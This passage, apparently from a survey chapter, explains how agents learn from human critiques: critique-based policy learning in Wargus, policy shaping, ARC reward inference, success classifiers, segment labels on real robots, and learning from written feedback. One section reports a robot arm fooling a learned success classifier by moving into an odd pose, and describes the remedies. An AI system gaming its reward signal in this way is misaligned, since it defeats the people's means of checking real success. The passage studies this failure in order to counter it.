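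*Q*(*O*) is the probability of the set *O*. Write *π*(*c*⁺) for the total probability that the policy gives to the actions marked good, and *π*(*c*⁻) for the total on those marked bad. The unmarked actions share the remainder, so the right-hand side becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon^{+})\,\pi(c^{+}) + \varepsilon^{-}\,\pi(c^{-}) + \delta\,\bigl[1-\pi(c^{+})-\pi(c^{-})\bigr]$$

and, after collecting terms,

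$$\delta + (1-\varepsilon^{+}-\delta)\,\pi(c^{+}) + (\varepsilon^{-}-\delta)\,\pi(c^{-})$$

The loss *L* is the negative logarithm of this expression, added up over all the states with marks. In their experiments Judah and colleagues assumed no noise and a bias of 0.5, which reduces it to

$$L(\theta, C) = -\sum_i \log\bigl(1 + \pi_\theta(c_i^{+}) - \pi_\theta(c_i^{-})\bigr) + \text{constant}$$

(The text of their paper drops the minus sign here, although their theorem has it. Without it, minimising the loss would favour the bad actions.)

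For example, a policy might give the four actions in a state probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user might mark the first action bad and the second good. The expected likelihood is then ½ × (1 + 0.3 − 0.4) = 0.45. If training changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected likelihood rises to ½ × (1 + 0.6 − 0.1) = 0.75. The two unmarked actions keep their probabilities and together contribute 0.15 to both values.

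A bad mark alone gives the policy much less direction. If the user had marked only the first action, the expected likelihood would start at 0.3 and could rise only to 0.5, when the policy avoids that action entirely. The loss would then be the same whichever of the other three actions the agent chose. The agent would need practice or another critique to find the best of them.

Changing the user model changes how much each mark counts. If the user model assumes that one mark in ten is wrong, the same shift in the policy raises the expected likelihood only from 0.46 to 0.70, so the marks affect the policy less. If good actions are rare and *δ* is 0.2, a good mark has four times the weight of a bad one, because the model already assumes that most actions are bad. Judah and colleagues did not test such settings, so their results show how the method works with a model that assumes users never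 make mistakes.

### Replaying real critiques in Wargus

The test was the five-against-five battle in the game Wargus, with the game's built-in program controlling the enemy. Every 20 game cycles, each of the agent's soldiers chose which of the ten soldiers on the map to attack, including friendly ones. All five used the same policy, which described each choice with 27 hand-written features, such as the target's health and the number of friendly soldiers already attacking it. The reward depended on damage inflicted and received, with a bonus or penalty for each death. A battle's score was the number of hit points left on the winning side, made negative if the agent lost.

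For a controlled test, the researchers reran the algorithm with critiques from the user study, using those from the best and the worst user on each of two maps. These users had each given between 33 and 115 marks. The table compares scores with all of a user's marks, averaged over five repetitions, to scores after the same amount of practice without critiques.

| User | Marks | Critiques alone | Critiques and 100 practice battles | 100 practice battles alone |
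|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 4, map 1 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 | −79.2 |
| User 3, map 1 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 | −79.2 |
| User 1, map 2 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 | −33.7 |
| User 2, map 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 | −33.7 |

On both maps, a few dozen marks improved the policy more than 500 battles of ordinary reinforcement learning, which reached only −7.4 on the first map and about 12 on the second. Combining the marks with practice battles improved the policy further, most of all for User 3, whose marks alone produced a losing policy.

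The number of marks did not reliably predict how much they helped. On the same map, the agent won easily with User 4's 33 marks but lost with User 3's 115. When the researchers used only part of each user's marks, 75% was enough for a winning policy in all four cases, but 25% never was. With 25% of User 2's marks, the agent scored −83.0 after 100 practice battles, worse than the −33.7 it reached with no critiques. Judah and colleagues name only one exception to their finding that more critique data helped, a dip in User 3's results, but their figures for User 2 show a second.

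### Ten people teaching the agent

In the user study, ten people each taught two versions of the agent, one that learned from critiques alone and one that learned from critiques plus practice. Each person used a different map for each version, and the researchers tried to balance the order. People had 30 minutes with the critique-only version and 60 minutes with the version that also practised, because they had to wait three to seven minutes during each practice stage. The table shows how many people trained an agent that reached each score.

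| Score reached | Critiques alone | Critiques and practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 50 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 80 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 100 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Nearly everyone did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though it had run for much longer. Practice had helped in the replays, but now it seemed to make results slightly worse. The difference at a score of 50 may be smaller than it looks, because the paper gives a total of 6 of 10, while its counts for the separate maps, 2 of 4 and 6 of 6, add up to 8. The paper's text agrees with the separate counts. If those are right, the gap is one person at a score of 50 and two at 80, which is weak evidence.

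Judah and colleagues offer several reasons why practice didn't help. The extra half hour with practice was meant to let people give both versions about the same amount of advice, but most gave nearly twice as much to the version without practice. That version responded almost at once, so they could see what their marks had done. After some practice stages, the agent had a poor policy that seemed to ignore their earlier critiques. Users found this frustrating, and the researchers think it lowered the quality of later critiques. The practice stages were also short, because users had to wait for them to end.

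These explanations fit the replays, in which practice improved the policy when the marks were held fixed. In the study, practice also reduced the number of marks. The researchers proposed a fairer test that would let people leave during practice and come back later, as they could with a real system.

### Policy shaping

A related method treats each "right" or "wrong" label as evidence about which action is best and combines that evidence with what the agent has learned from reward. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, designed it for real-time feedback and left for later work the question of which action a real person's label refers to. The same calculation works on marks from a recording, where it is almost always clear which action each mark refers to.

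Its main parameter is the consistency *C*, the probability that a label is correct. (This *C* has nothing to do with the set of critiques in Judah's objective.) Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for one action in one state. If an action is as likely to be good as bad before anyone comments, and each label is an independent piece of evidence, the probability that it is good is

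$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With *C* = 0.7, one net "right" label gives 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. With *C* = 0.5, the labels are no better than chance, so the result is always 0.5.

The agent then multiplies this probability by the one from its own learning and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the coffee robot has learned from reward to go over the laptop with probability 0.6 and take the detour with probability 0.4. One "wrong" label for going over the laptop lowers that route's weight to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, while the unlabelled detour gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The robot now takes the detour 53% of the time, and after three "wrong" labels it does so about 82% of the time. The labels never enter the reward, so the robot has no reason to repeat an action to collect praise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement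 Learning* (2026) therefore classes the method as guidance on the policy and separates it from methods that replace the reward with human feedback.

Griffith and colleagues tested their full algorithm, policy shaping, in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. On a scale where 0 means no better than learning without a teacher and 1 is the most reward possible, it scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger when every label was correct. The best of three methods that first turned the labels into numerical rewards scored 0.58 and 0.16. When only 55% of the labels were correct, policy shaping did about as well in Pac-Man as an agent with no teacher, while the other three methods did worse, one of them far worse. But one of those three learned faster than policy shaping in Pac-Man when half the actions were labelled and 80% of the labels were correct.

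These tests gave the algorithm the true value of *C*, which nobody knows for a real person. When the researchers supplied wrong values in a further experiment, setting *C* too low wasted the feedback. Setting it too high did no harm in these games, though the researchers warn that doing so could lock in a bad policy when labels are scarce.

Their full algorithm also assumes that the teacher sees only one action as best in each state, so they took points off the alternatives to keep this true. Any-label learning avoids that assumption, and the first test with people suggests that the assumption matters. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) showed 26 volunteers recorded games of Pac-Man, which paused after each move so that the volunteers could press a key for "correct" or "bad". The experimenters had played these games, so the learning agent received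 critiques of someone else's play. The agent then played 1,000 games with the labels fixed and *C* set at 0.7.

With the volunteers' labels, the agent averaged 462 points a game on one board and 413 on another. It averaged 426 and 354 with no teacher, and 444 and 372 with a simulated one. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked down any move that departed from it, even if it was part of another way to win. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' labels were more useful because the volunteers could accept several strategies.

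On average, the volunteers said nothing about 30% of the moves, so the algorithm had to interpret their silence. Counting silence as "good" led to faster learning than counting it as "bad" on both boards, even for people who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. People may stay quiet when they are satisfied. Another possible explanation is that the recorded moves were much better than random ones. The researchers found that labelling every recorded move "good" worked better than labelling every one "bad". If the recordings showed a poor player, counting silence as "good" might help much less.

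The formula also treats repeated labels as independent evidence, which they often aren't. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. Three "right" labels from one confused person therefore do not make an action 93% likely to be good.

A later version of the method deals with two of these problems and moves the feedback to the end of the run. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), the agent finishes an episode, the algorithm selects the actions whose merit is most uncertain, and several trainers judge only those. The algorithm estimates each trainer's consistency as the answers come in. Even a trainer who is right 30% of the time then becomes useful, because the algorithm learns to treat that trainer's answers as evidence for the opposite.

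The trainers were simulated, with consistencies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In one task, the agent gave insulin to virtual diabetes patients. A virtual adult's blood glucose stayed in the target range 60.6% of the time during training without feedback, 80.4% with feedback on randomly chosen actions, and 88.6% with feedback on uncertain actions. For all three patients, most of the gain came from having feedback at all. Choosing which actions to ask about made little difference in a taxi game with many good routes, but helped more in mazes where every successful route passed through particular gates.

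### Bad marks and modern robots

All of these methods can lower the probability of a bad action because their policies choose from a short list. Many current robot controllers instead produce continuous arm movements by flow matching, which refines random noise step by step into a movement. Such a controller does not directly output a probability that a loss like Judah's could lower. A "bad" label is also less informative for continuous movements, because ruling out one movement leaves countless others, most of them useless, whereas ruling out one of four listed actions leaves only three.

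*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model critic to cut finished robot runs into four kinds of segment: progress, idling, movements that lead to failure, and recoveries. The controller trains on the progress and recovery segments, together with recordings of people taking over from the robot. The researchers found no sufficiently reliable way to use the failure segments as negative examples, so they discard them. With the same amount of human takeover data, adding the progress and recovery segments made the gain in success rate 1.5 to 3 times as large as the gain from takeovers alone.

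One alternative is to train on good and bad behaviour together, with the label as an extra input, and then run the finished controller with the label set to "good". *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tried this on a robot that plays chess, with labels from a learned value function instead of a person. The label affected the controller's behaviour, with a success rate of 30% when it was set to "good" and 24% when it was set to "bad". But with no label the controller succeeded 26% of the time, and the failed runs brought no measurable benefit.

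*Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026) had more success by pairing each bad stretch with a better one. The system returns the robot to an earlier point, where a person performs the stretch properly. The controller then learns from the human version as a positive example and its own as a negative one. The trained controller plugged in an Ethernet cable in 70% of attempts, a higher rate than two other training methods achieved with the same data. Here the person supplies a correction as well as a judgement. None of the three projects tests whether a controller of this kind can improve when a person marks a finished run as bad without supplying a better movement.

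### What the marks cannot reach

A mark applies to one action in one state, and whether it affects other states depends on how the policy describes states. Judah's policy gave each action a probability proportional to exp(*f*(*s*,*a*)·*θ*), where *f*(*s*,*a*) is the list of features and *θ* is the weights. A mark changes the weights, which apply in every state. A mark against a soldier attacking a healthy enemy alone therefore also discourages similar attacks by other soldiers later, which is how 33 marks could be enough to win a whole battle.

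The same mechanism can apply a mark too widely or too narrowly. Suppose the coffee robot's only features are the length of its route and the height of the cup. Going over a laptop and going over a bare desk then look identical, so a bad mark for the first discourages the second just as much. Now add a feature that equals 1 when there are electronics under the cup. The mark can lower that feature's weight, and the robot will then need no further critique to avoid carrying coffee over a phone. But the feature is 0 for a stack of exam papers, so the robot will carry coffee over those as readily as before, because it received only the mark and not the person's reason, which also applied to the papers.

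The original form of policy shaping uses no features. It keeps a separate count for every action in every state, so a label for one state does not carry over to other states. In a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, the method still sped up learning, but the simulated teacher labelled about half of all moves over tens of thousands of games, which no person would do. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz) replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is good, so that similar states share labels. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average. The network still has to learn from the labels which similarities matter, and a handful of labels may fit many different answers.

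Even good features don't help when the right action changes but the purpose stays the same. If someone moves the laptop to the other side of the desk, swinging left, which was marked good yesterday, now takes the coffee over the keyboard. The person objected to coffee above electronics, but a policy trained on marked actions learns only which way to swing. This is the main argument for using the marks to infer a reward function, which the robot could use to work out a new route by itself.

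## Inferring a reward function from good and bad segments

Cui and Niekum built an algorithm, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), that infers a reward function from segments marked good or bad. It looks for rewards that would explain the marks, so the robot can plan a new route by itself when the laptop moves. The critic doesn't need to understand the robot's controls or even be present, so a robot that runs into trouble could send a record of its attempt to a remote call centre.

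The reward is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the length of the route and whether there are electronics under the cup. Inferring the reward means estimating the weights. The robot must then turn the reward into behaviour, so it needs a model of how its actions change its surroundings. The features limit what the robot can learn, as they do when marks change the policy directly.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

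Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from behaviour, usually demonstrations, to the reward function behind it. The problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so no demonstration can contradict it. The Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, therefore spreads its belief over many candidate reward functions. It starts with a prior probability for each candidate *R* and, as evidence *D* comes in, favours the candidates that made the evidence likely:

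$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R)$$

The method needs a model of the teacher to calculate how likely a demonstration is. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common choice, a softmax, in which the teacher picks an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. The value *Q*(*s*,*a*,*R*) is the return the robot can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible under the reward function *R*. Each action counts as separate evidence, so the method can learn from a segment without a full run.

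### From a mark to a belief

ARC uses the softmax as the probability that the critic calls an action good, and the remainder as the probability that the critic calls it bad:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q(s,b,R)}}, \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s,a,R) = 1 - P(\text{good} \mid s,a,R)$$

The confidence *α* sets how reliable the algorithm assumes the marks are. The likelihood of a whole critique is the product of these probabilities over every action in every segment.

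Suppose the coffee robot has reached the edge of the desk and has two theories: that the person cares only about speed, or that the person also wants coffee kept away from electronics. The table gives made-up action values under each theory and the resulting chance of a "good" mark when *α* = 1.

| Action | Value, speed only | Chance of "good" | Value, avoid electronics | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
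| Swing straight over the laptop | 2 | 61% | 0 | 8% |
| Go around the laptop | 1 | 22% | 2 | 61% |
| Lift the cup higher first | 0 | 8% | 1 | 22% |
| Let go of the cup | 0 | 8% | 0 | 8% |

The 61% in the top row is *e*² divided by *e*² + *e* + 1 + 1, or 7.39 / 12.11. If the robot starts with equal belief in both theories and the person marks the swing over the laptop as good, its belief in "speed only" becomes 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.083), or 88%. If the person marks the swing as bad, the belief falls to 0.39 / (0.39 + 0.917), or 30%. The good mark shifts the belief further because it picks out one action from four, while the bad mark only excludes one.

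### When two actions are equally good

The model handles ties badly. Cui and Niekum define the good actions in a state as all those with the highest value, explicitly allowing for several. But the softmax probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so two equally good actions can get at most 0.5 each, however high the confidence. With values of 2, 2, 0 and 0 and *α* = 1, each gets 0.44, although a critic who never made mistakes would call both good every time. The formula gives the probability that someone choosing a single action would pick this one, whereas the critic is answering a yes-or-no question about one action.

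This can distort the robot's belief. Suppose that under one theory the routes to the left and right of the laptop are equally good, and under another only the left route is good. The person marks the left route as good. Both theories predict that mark, so it should not favour either. But with very high confidence, the formula gives the mark a probability of 0.5 under the tie and 1 under the left-only theory. This doubles the odds the robot assigns to the left-only theory relative to the tie, although the person never expressed a preference for the left route over the right. A good mark on the right route would correct the mistake, but the robot may never ask for one.

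Judah's any-label model avoids the problem by giving each action its own probability of being good. ARC could do something similar by dividing by the largest term instead of the sum:

$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,R) = e^{\alpha\left(Q(s,a,R) - \max_b Q(s,b,R)\right)}$$

Every best action then gets a probability of 1, and the model would need a separate way to account for careless marks. The original formula has the useful side effect of letting good marks count against the theory that no action is better than another. In a state with four actions, each good mark has only a 25% probability under that theory. With the changed formula, the robot would need bad marks to reject it.

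### Choosing which run to show

The weights can take any values, so ARC cannot list every candidate reward function and instead samples them by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a random reward function, changes it slightly, and solves the task again to get the new action values. If the changed version fits the marks better, ARC moves to it; otherwise, ARC moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new fit to the old. Reward functions that explain the marks well therefore appear often among the samples.

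The samples also let the robot predict what it would learn from a mark before asking for it. For one action, the expected information gain is

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(B_{\text{good}} \,\|\, B) + P(\text{bad})\,D(B_{\text{bad}} \,\|\, B)$$

*B* is the current belief, *B* with a subscript is the belief after that mark, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved. The weights matter because a very surprising mark would change the belief a lot but is unlikely. In the coffee example, settling which theory is right would take 1 bit. A mark on the swing over the laptop provides 0.24 bits on average, a mark on the detour 0.11 and a mark on lifting the cup 0.03. A mark on letting go provides no information, because both theories predict the same mark.

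To get a full critique, the robot has to choose a whole run. With four actions and eight steps, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences from each starting state, too many to evaluate. Building a run by adding the most informative action at each step would be faster, but the result could wander back and forth between two places, which a person would struggle to judge. ARC instead generates each candidate run by picking one of the sampled reward functions and following the best policy for it, so the behaviour has a consistent purpose that a person can recognise. For example, one run might optimise only for speed, while another might keep well clear of electronics.

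ARC then scores each candidate by adding up the information gain of its actions:

$$G(p) = \sum_i \beta^i\, G(s_i, a_i)$$

The robot evaluates each later action as if the earlier ones had received the marks it predicted. Later actions depend on more of these assumptions, so *β* = 0.9 gives them less weight. The robot shows the person the run with the highest score.

ARC takes a great deal of computing because it runs the sampling procedure twice for every action in every candidate run, and each step of the procedure solves the whole task again. When Brown and colleagues timed it on a grid of 64 squares, one query took about 866 seconds, which is longer than most people would wait between runs. Their alternative took 0.01 seconds, though it learned less from each query. It works out the robot's best policy so far, then finds the starting state from which that policy could do worst, measured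 by the 95th percentile of its loss under the reward functions that still seem plausible. The robot shows the person a run of its current policy from that state, and stops asking when this loss falls below a chosen limit.

Other researchers have also used information gain to choose which kind of feedback to request. *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (Callaghan, 2023) describes INQUIRE, a system that lets a robot ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a good-or-bad verdict on one run. INQUIRE estimates how much each request would reveal about the reward weights and can take into account how much effort it requires from the person. In four simulated domains, it learned more accurate reward functions than two methods that used one type of feedback or a fixed sequence of types. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement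 Learning* (2024) applies the same measure to requests for full demonstrations.

### What ARC's experiments found

Cui and Niekum tested ARC on 8×8 grids in which a robot could move up, down, left or right. Each square had a random set of features with random weights. They ran 100 experiments each with 8, 16, 32 and 48 features. They generated the critiques using an optimal policy for the true rewards rather than collecting them from people.

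"Active Reward Learning from Critiques" compares ARC with two alternatives. One asked for critiques of runs chosen at random. The other, an algorithm by Lopes and others, asked for the correct action in the eight states where it was least certain. The paper evaluates each method by policy loss, which is how much less return the learned policy earns than the best policy.

With 48 features, ARC did much better per query than random runs. The algorithm that asked for correct actions was ahead at first, as Cui and Niekum had expected, because a correct action gives more information than a "bad" label. ARC slowly caught up. After 12 queries the two were very close, and ARC was ahead in the grids with fewer features.

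ARC did best of the three when the researchers counted labelling effort instead of queries. A run of eight steps needed about two cuts on average, so a few marks labelled all eight steps. But this result depends on counting one cut, one label and one demonstrated action as equal effort. The researchers had no human participants whose time they could measure, and watching the run and finding the right place to cut it may take longer than naming an action.

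In the grids with 16 features, Cui and Niekum also made 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels noisy. With 40% noise, lowering the confidence *α* from 100 improved the results, because the model treats mistaken labels as very unlikely when *α* is high. For example, in a state with two actions whose true values differ by 0.05, the probability of mistakenly labelling the better action "bad" is 0.7% at *α* = 100, so a single mistake nearly rules out the true reward function. At *α* = 10 the probability is 38%, and the true reward function can remain plausible after several mistakes. The main experiments set *α* at 200, which is probably suitable only for a critic that never errs.

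In a further simulation, the robot learned where to place an object in relation to two others on a table. Cui and Niekum used 32 features and tested four sets of true rewards 100 times each. After five queries, ARC had a lower policy loss than both alternatives and was less uncertain about the rewards. They attribute this mainly to the small size of the task, where a few labels are enough to predict information gain fairly accurately. One of the four reward sets had several equally good actions in some states. ARC could learn about all of them from runs, while the algorithm that asked for correct actions could not collect every one. ARC therefore did better overall despite the flaw in the formula, but the published results average over the four sets and don't show how it did on the one with ties.

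These experiments support the way ARC chooses its questions. They provide little evidence about the benefit of inferring a reward function, because the robot was tested on the same grid or table it had asked about. Cui and Niekum planned a study in which people would mark the runs of a real mobile robot. The 2019 follow-up again tested its critique queries on grids.

### Training a success classifier

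A simpler approach skips the reasoning about possible reward functions. The researchers collect situations that a person has labelled as success or failure, train a classifier on them, and use its output as the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, did this with camera images. The reward for an image *s* was the logarithm of the predicted probability of success:

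$$r(s) = \log p(\text{success} \mid s)$$

This probability often rises smoothly as the robot gets closer to the goal, so it can guide the robot before it has ever succeeded.

The classifier can produce false positives, because the robot searches for whatever earns a high score and may find situations unlike anything in the training data. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that had to push an object onto a marker. It moved its arm into an odd position, and the classifier reported a success probability of 1.0 although the object was still in the wrong place.

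Singh and colleagues combined two remedies. The first came from an earlier method, VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier to distinguish the person's examples of success from images of what the robot currently does. If the robot finds a way to fool the classifier, those images soon become examples of failure. The second was to show the person, at regular intervals, the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and ask for a yes or no. They chose highly rated images because only those can be false positives. They had also tried the usual rule of asking about the most uncertain image, but it did not work very well.

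They tested the methods on a real robot arm, with 80 example images of success per task. The table shows success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Questions to the person | Plain classifier | VICE alone | Questions alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

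Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, and the person judged fewer than one in 200 of the situations the robot encountered. Few methods that learn from verdicts have achieved comparable results on a physical robot. But the person judged single images, and a classifier of this kind scores only the result, not how the robot reached it, so it would not penalise the route over the laptop.

If people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can fit the reward function by regression. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants rated recorded behaviour from two simulated movement tasks in a session of about an hour. The researchers fitted a reward function to 100 of each person's ratings and trained a new agent on it.

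Recent robot projects start from large reward models pretrained on many videos, but false positives are still a problem. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) tested one such model, Robometer, on a real robot arm stacking cups. The arm succeeded in 45% of trials without further training, but in 5% after reinforcement learning with Robometer's scores. Some cups were already stacked when the task began, and in one recorded example the model rated the task about half done before any cup had moved.

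The researchers then adapted Robometer with examples of failure, most of which a person had given partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three tasks, the average success rate after reinforcement learning rose from 40% with the original model to between 60% and 73%, depending on where the failures came from. Only one of the four sources consisted of the robot's own attempts. In the others, an operator guided the arm through deliberate mistakes, a person made the mistakes by hand, or a simulator generated and labelled them. With ten of the robot's own attempts per task, the adapted model was better than the original at judging other runs, but with twenty it was worse, possibly because the extra data came with longer training.

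Besides the model's score, these robots received a human judgement of whether each practice attempt succeeded. According to *FLORA* (2026), such human labels are how real-world robots usually learn whether an episode succeeded. The paper proposes replacing the person with a reward model that rates completion from 1 to 5.

### Segment marks from people on real robots

Two projects from 2026 are closer to Cui and Niekum's use of segments, because people mark stretches of real robot recordings. Both train a model to predict how much of the task is complete and treat a rise in predicted progress as a reward. Neither keeps a range of possible reward functions or chooses which run to show.

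In *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people label stretches of a recording as progress, regress or standing still. A model learns to predict these labels and then labels further recordings by itself. The system adds up the predicted changes to get a progress curve, and the robot imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that advanced the task and little or none on those that set it back. A two-armed robot trained this way took a towel from a pile, folded it and put it in a box in 99.4% of trials. Most of the 972 recordings were expert demonstrations and the rest were corrections, so people were largely labelling human-controlled behaviour rather than criticising what the robot had done on its own.

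Adding up changes in progress doesn't settle how much a mistake should lower the total. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, give the example of a robot that drops a screw while assembling a model aeroplane. If progress falls a little with each moment of regress, the progress curve stays close to its level before the screw fell, although the work on that screw is lost. If the regress lasts long enough, the curve may also fall so far that parts already in place no longer count.

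Their annotators therefore mark where each subtask ends, along with any stretches that were clumsy or lost ground. Everything unmarked counts as normal. If the robot has completed *k* of *K* subtasks and a fraction *p* of the next one, its progress is

$$P = \frac{k + p}{K}$$

When six of nine subtasks are complete and the screw is halfway in, the completed fraction of the current subtask, *p*, is 0.5 and overall progress is 6.5/9. If the screw falls, *p* drops to zero and overall progress drops to 6/9. *p* rises more slowly during clumsy stretches. Twelve annotators tried the method on 100 recordings, and it took them less time than assigning progress scores directly.

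To check whether the marks were useful, Cao and colleagues trained Robometer on progress curves built from them and compared this version with one trained on Robometer's original targets. They showed each version pairs of moments from the same subtask, one executed well and one badly. In the aeroplane task, the version trained on the marks scored the better moment higher 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the other version. In a car-assembly task, the figures were 87% and 76%.

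They also tested a case in which verdicts on whole runs are no help because every run succeeded. They collected 12 new runs per task and trained one policy to imitate every action equally and another to give more weight to actions that their reward model had scored as progress. The weighted policy assembled the aeroplane in 9 of 12 trials and the car in 8, compared with 6 and 5 for the unweighted policy. The differences are small for so few trials, but both favour the weighted policy.

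Cao and colleagues also used Grana to test whether a reward function carries over to new situations. They trained the reward model on 200 tasks and used it to score recordings of two others, for which it had received no marks. Robots trained on these scores by reinforcement learning inserted a star-shaped piece in 13 of 20 trials and moved tubes to a rack in 8 of 12, compared with 10 of 20 and 5 of 12 for the best competing source of rewards. So what the model had learned from people's marks was of some use in tasks that nobody had marked. However, the researchers compared Grana only with other ways of scoring behaviour, not with a policy trained directly on the same marks.

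## Learning from critiques that people write in words

A mark identifies a bad action, but the learner needs many more marks to work out why it was bad. A written comment can give the reason at once. The coffee drinker objected that the robot had carried the cup over an open laptop, which one drop could have ruined. The same reason applies to a phone or a stack of exam papers, but not to a bare desk or an empty cup. It implies that the robot should never carry drinks over things that liquid can damage, and the robot could follow this rule before making a mistake near a phone.

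A critic may add an instruction, such as "go behind the laptop next time", to explain how to correct the behaviour. This is the easiest part of a critique to act on but the least general, because the agent can't follow it if the laptop is against a wall.

However, words are harder to use than marks. A "bad" label on steps 4 and 5 refers to two definite actions, but the learner has to work out whether "too close" refers to the laptop or to the person's elbow.

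### Imitation learning from language feedback

One solution is to let a language model do the interpreting. Scheurer and colleagues tried this in 2022 with their 100 critiques of summaries, and the method later got the name Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). One round has five steps:

1. A language model writes an answer *x*₀ to a task *t*.
2. A person writes a critique *f* of the answer.
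3. A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the answer and the critique, and writes one or more refinements *x*₁.
4. A selector picks the best refinement. It may be a language model or an automatic test.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model to produce the chosen refinement from the task alone.

Because of step 5, the finished model needs no critiques when people use it. They have done their work during training.

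*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from programming. The task was to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, and the model's program sorted the list and added the first three. The critic pointed out that these were the smallest numbers but not the smallest positive ones, and that the program had to ignore negatives and zero. The refinement has one extra line that removes them.

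### The target distribution

ILF looks like a practical recipe, but its developers also derive it from a formal goal. The clearest version is by Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*. They start with a reward *R*(*x*,*t*) that measures how good answer *x* is for task *t*, and define an ideal model that gives better answers more probability:

$$\pi^*_t(x) \propto e^{\beta R(x,t)}$$

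The larger *β* is, the more strongly the ideal model favours the best answers. The aim is to bring the real model *π*_θ as close as possible to this target, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_t \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_x \pi^*_t(x)\log \pi^*_t(x) \;-\; \sum_x \pi^*_t(x)\log \pi_\theta(x\mid t)$$

Training can't change the first sum, because it does not contain *θ*. Minimising the rest is ordinary supervised learning on answers drawn from the target. But nobody can draw answers from the target, since that would require a model that already writes ideal answers. ILF draws them from the critique-and-refine procedure instead:

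$$q_t(x_1) = \sum_{x_0,f} \pi_\theta(x_0\mid t)\; p(f\mid t,x_0)\; \pi_\psi(x_1\mid t,x_0,f)$$

The three factors are the model's first answer, the person's critique and the refiner's revision. Weighting each refinement in proportion to *π*\*/*q* corrects for drawing from *q* instead of the target. Nobody can calculate *q* either, because it sums over every possible answer and critique. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that *q* is about the same for every refinement, on the grounds that human feedback is good. The weights then depend only on *βR*.

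Suppose three refinements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. With *β* = 1, their weights are 41%, 31% and 28%. With *β* = 20, the best one gets 99.7%. ILF takes *β* to infinity, so only the best refinement *x*₁\* remains for each task, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\log \pi_\theta(x_1^*\mid t)\right]$$

This is fine-tuning on the chosen refinements, as in step 5. The derivation shows what the procedure would achieve if *R* measured quality correctly and the critiques led to good candidates, but it doesn't support either assumption. The person's critiques affect only which refinements are available, while the selector supplies *R*.

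With *β* at infinity, the target keeps only the highest-scoring answers, as reward maximisation would. This also weakens a contrast that Chen and colleagues draw between reinforcement learning, which seeks the policy with the highest reward, and ILF, which they expect to produce a variety of good answers. Any remaining variety in ILF's answers comes from stopping early and from having few refinements to choose among.

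### From 100 critiques to 5,000

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers wrote the 100 critiques themselves. The refiner produced 20 revisions of each summary, and the selector chose the one most similar to the critique, as measured by a model that turns texts into vectors. Raters then compared the fine-tuned models' summaries of 100 new Reddit posts with the summaries the posters had written themselves. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the chosen revisions won 51% of these comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, while GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries won 44%. Each figure had a standard error of 5 points, so the difference was too small to establish that the critiques had helped.

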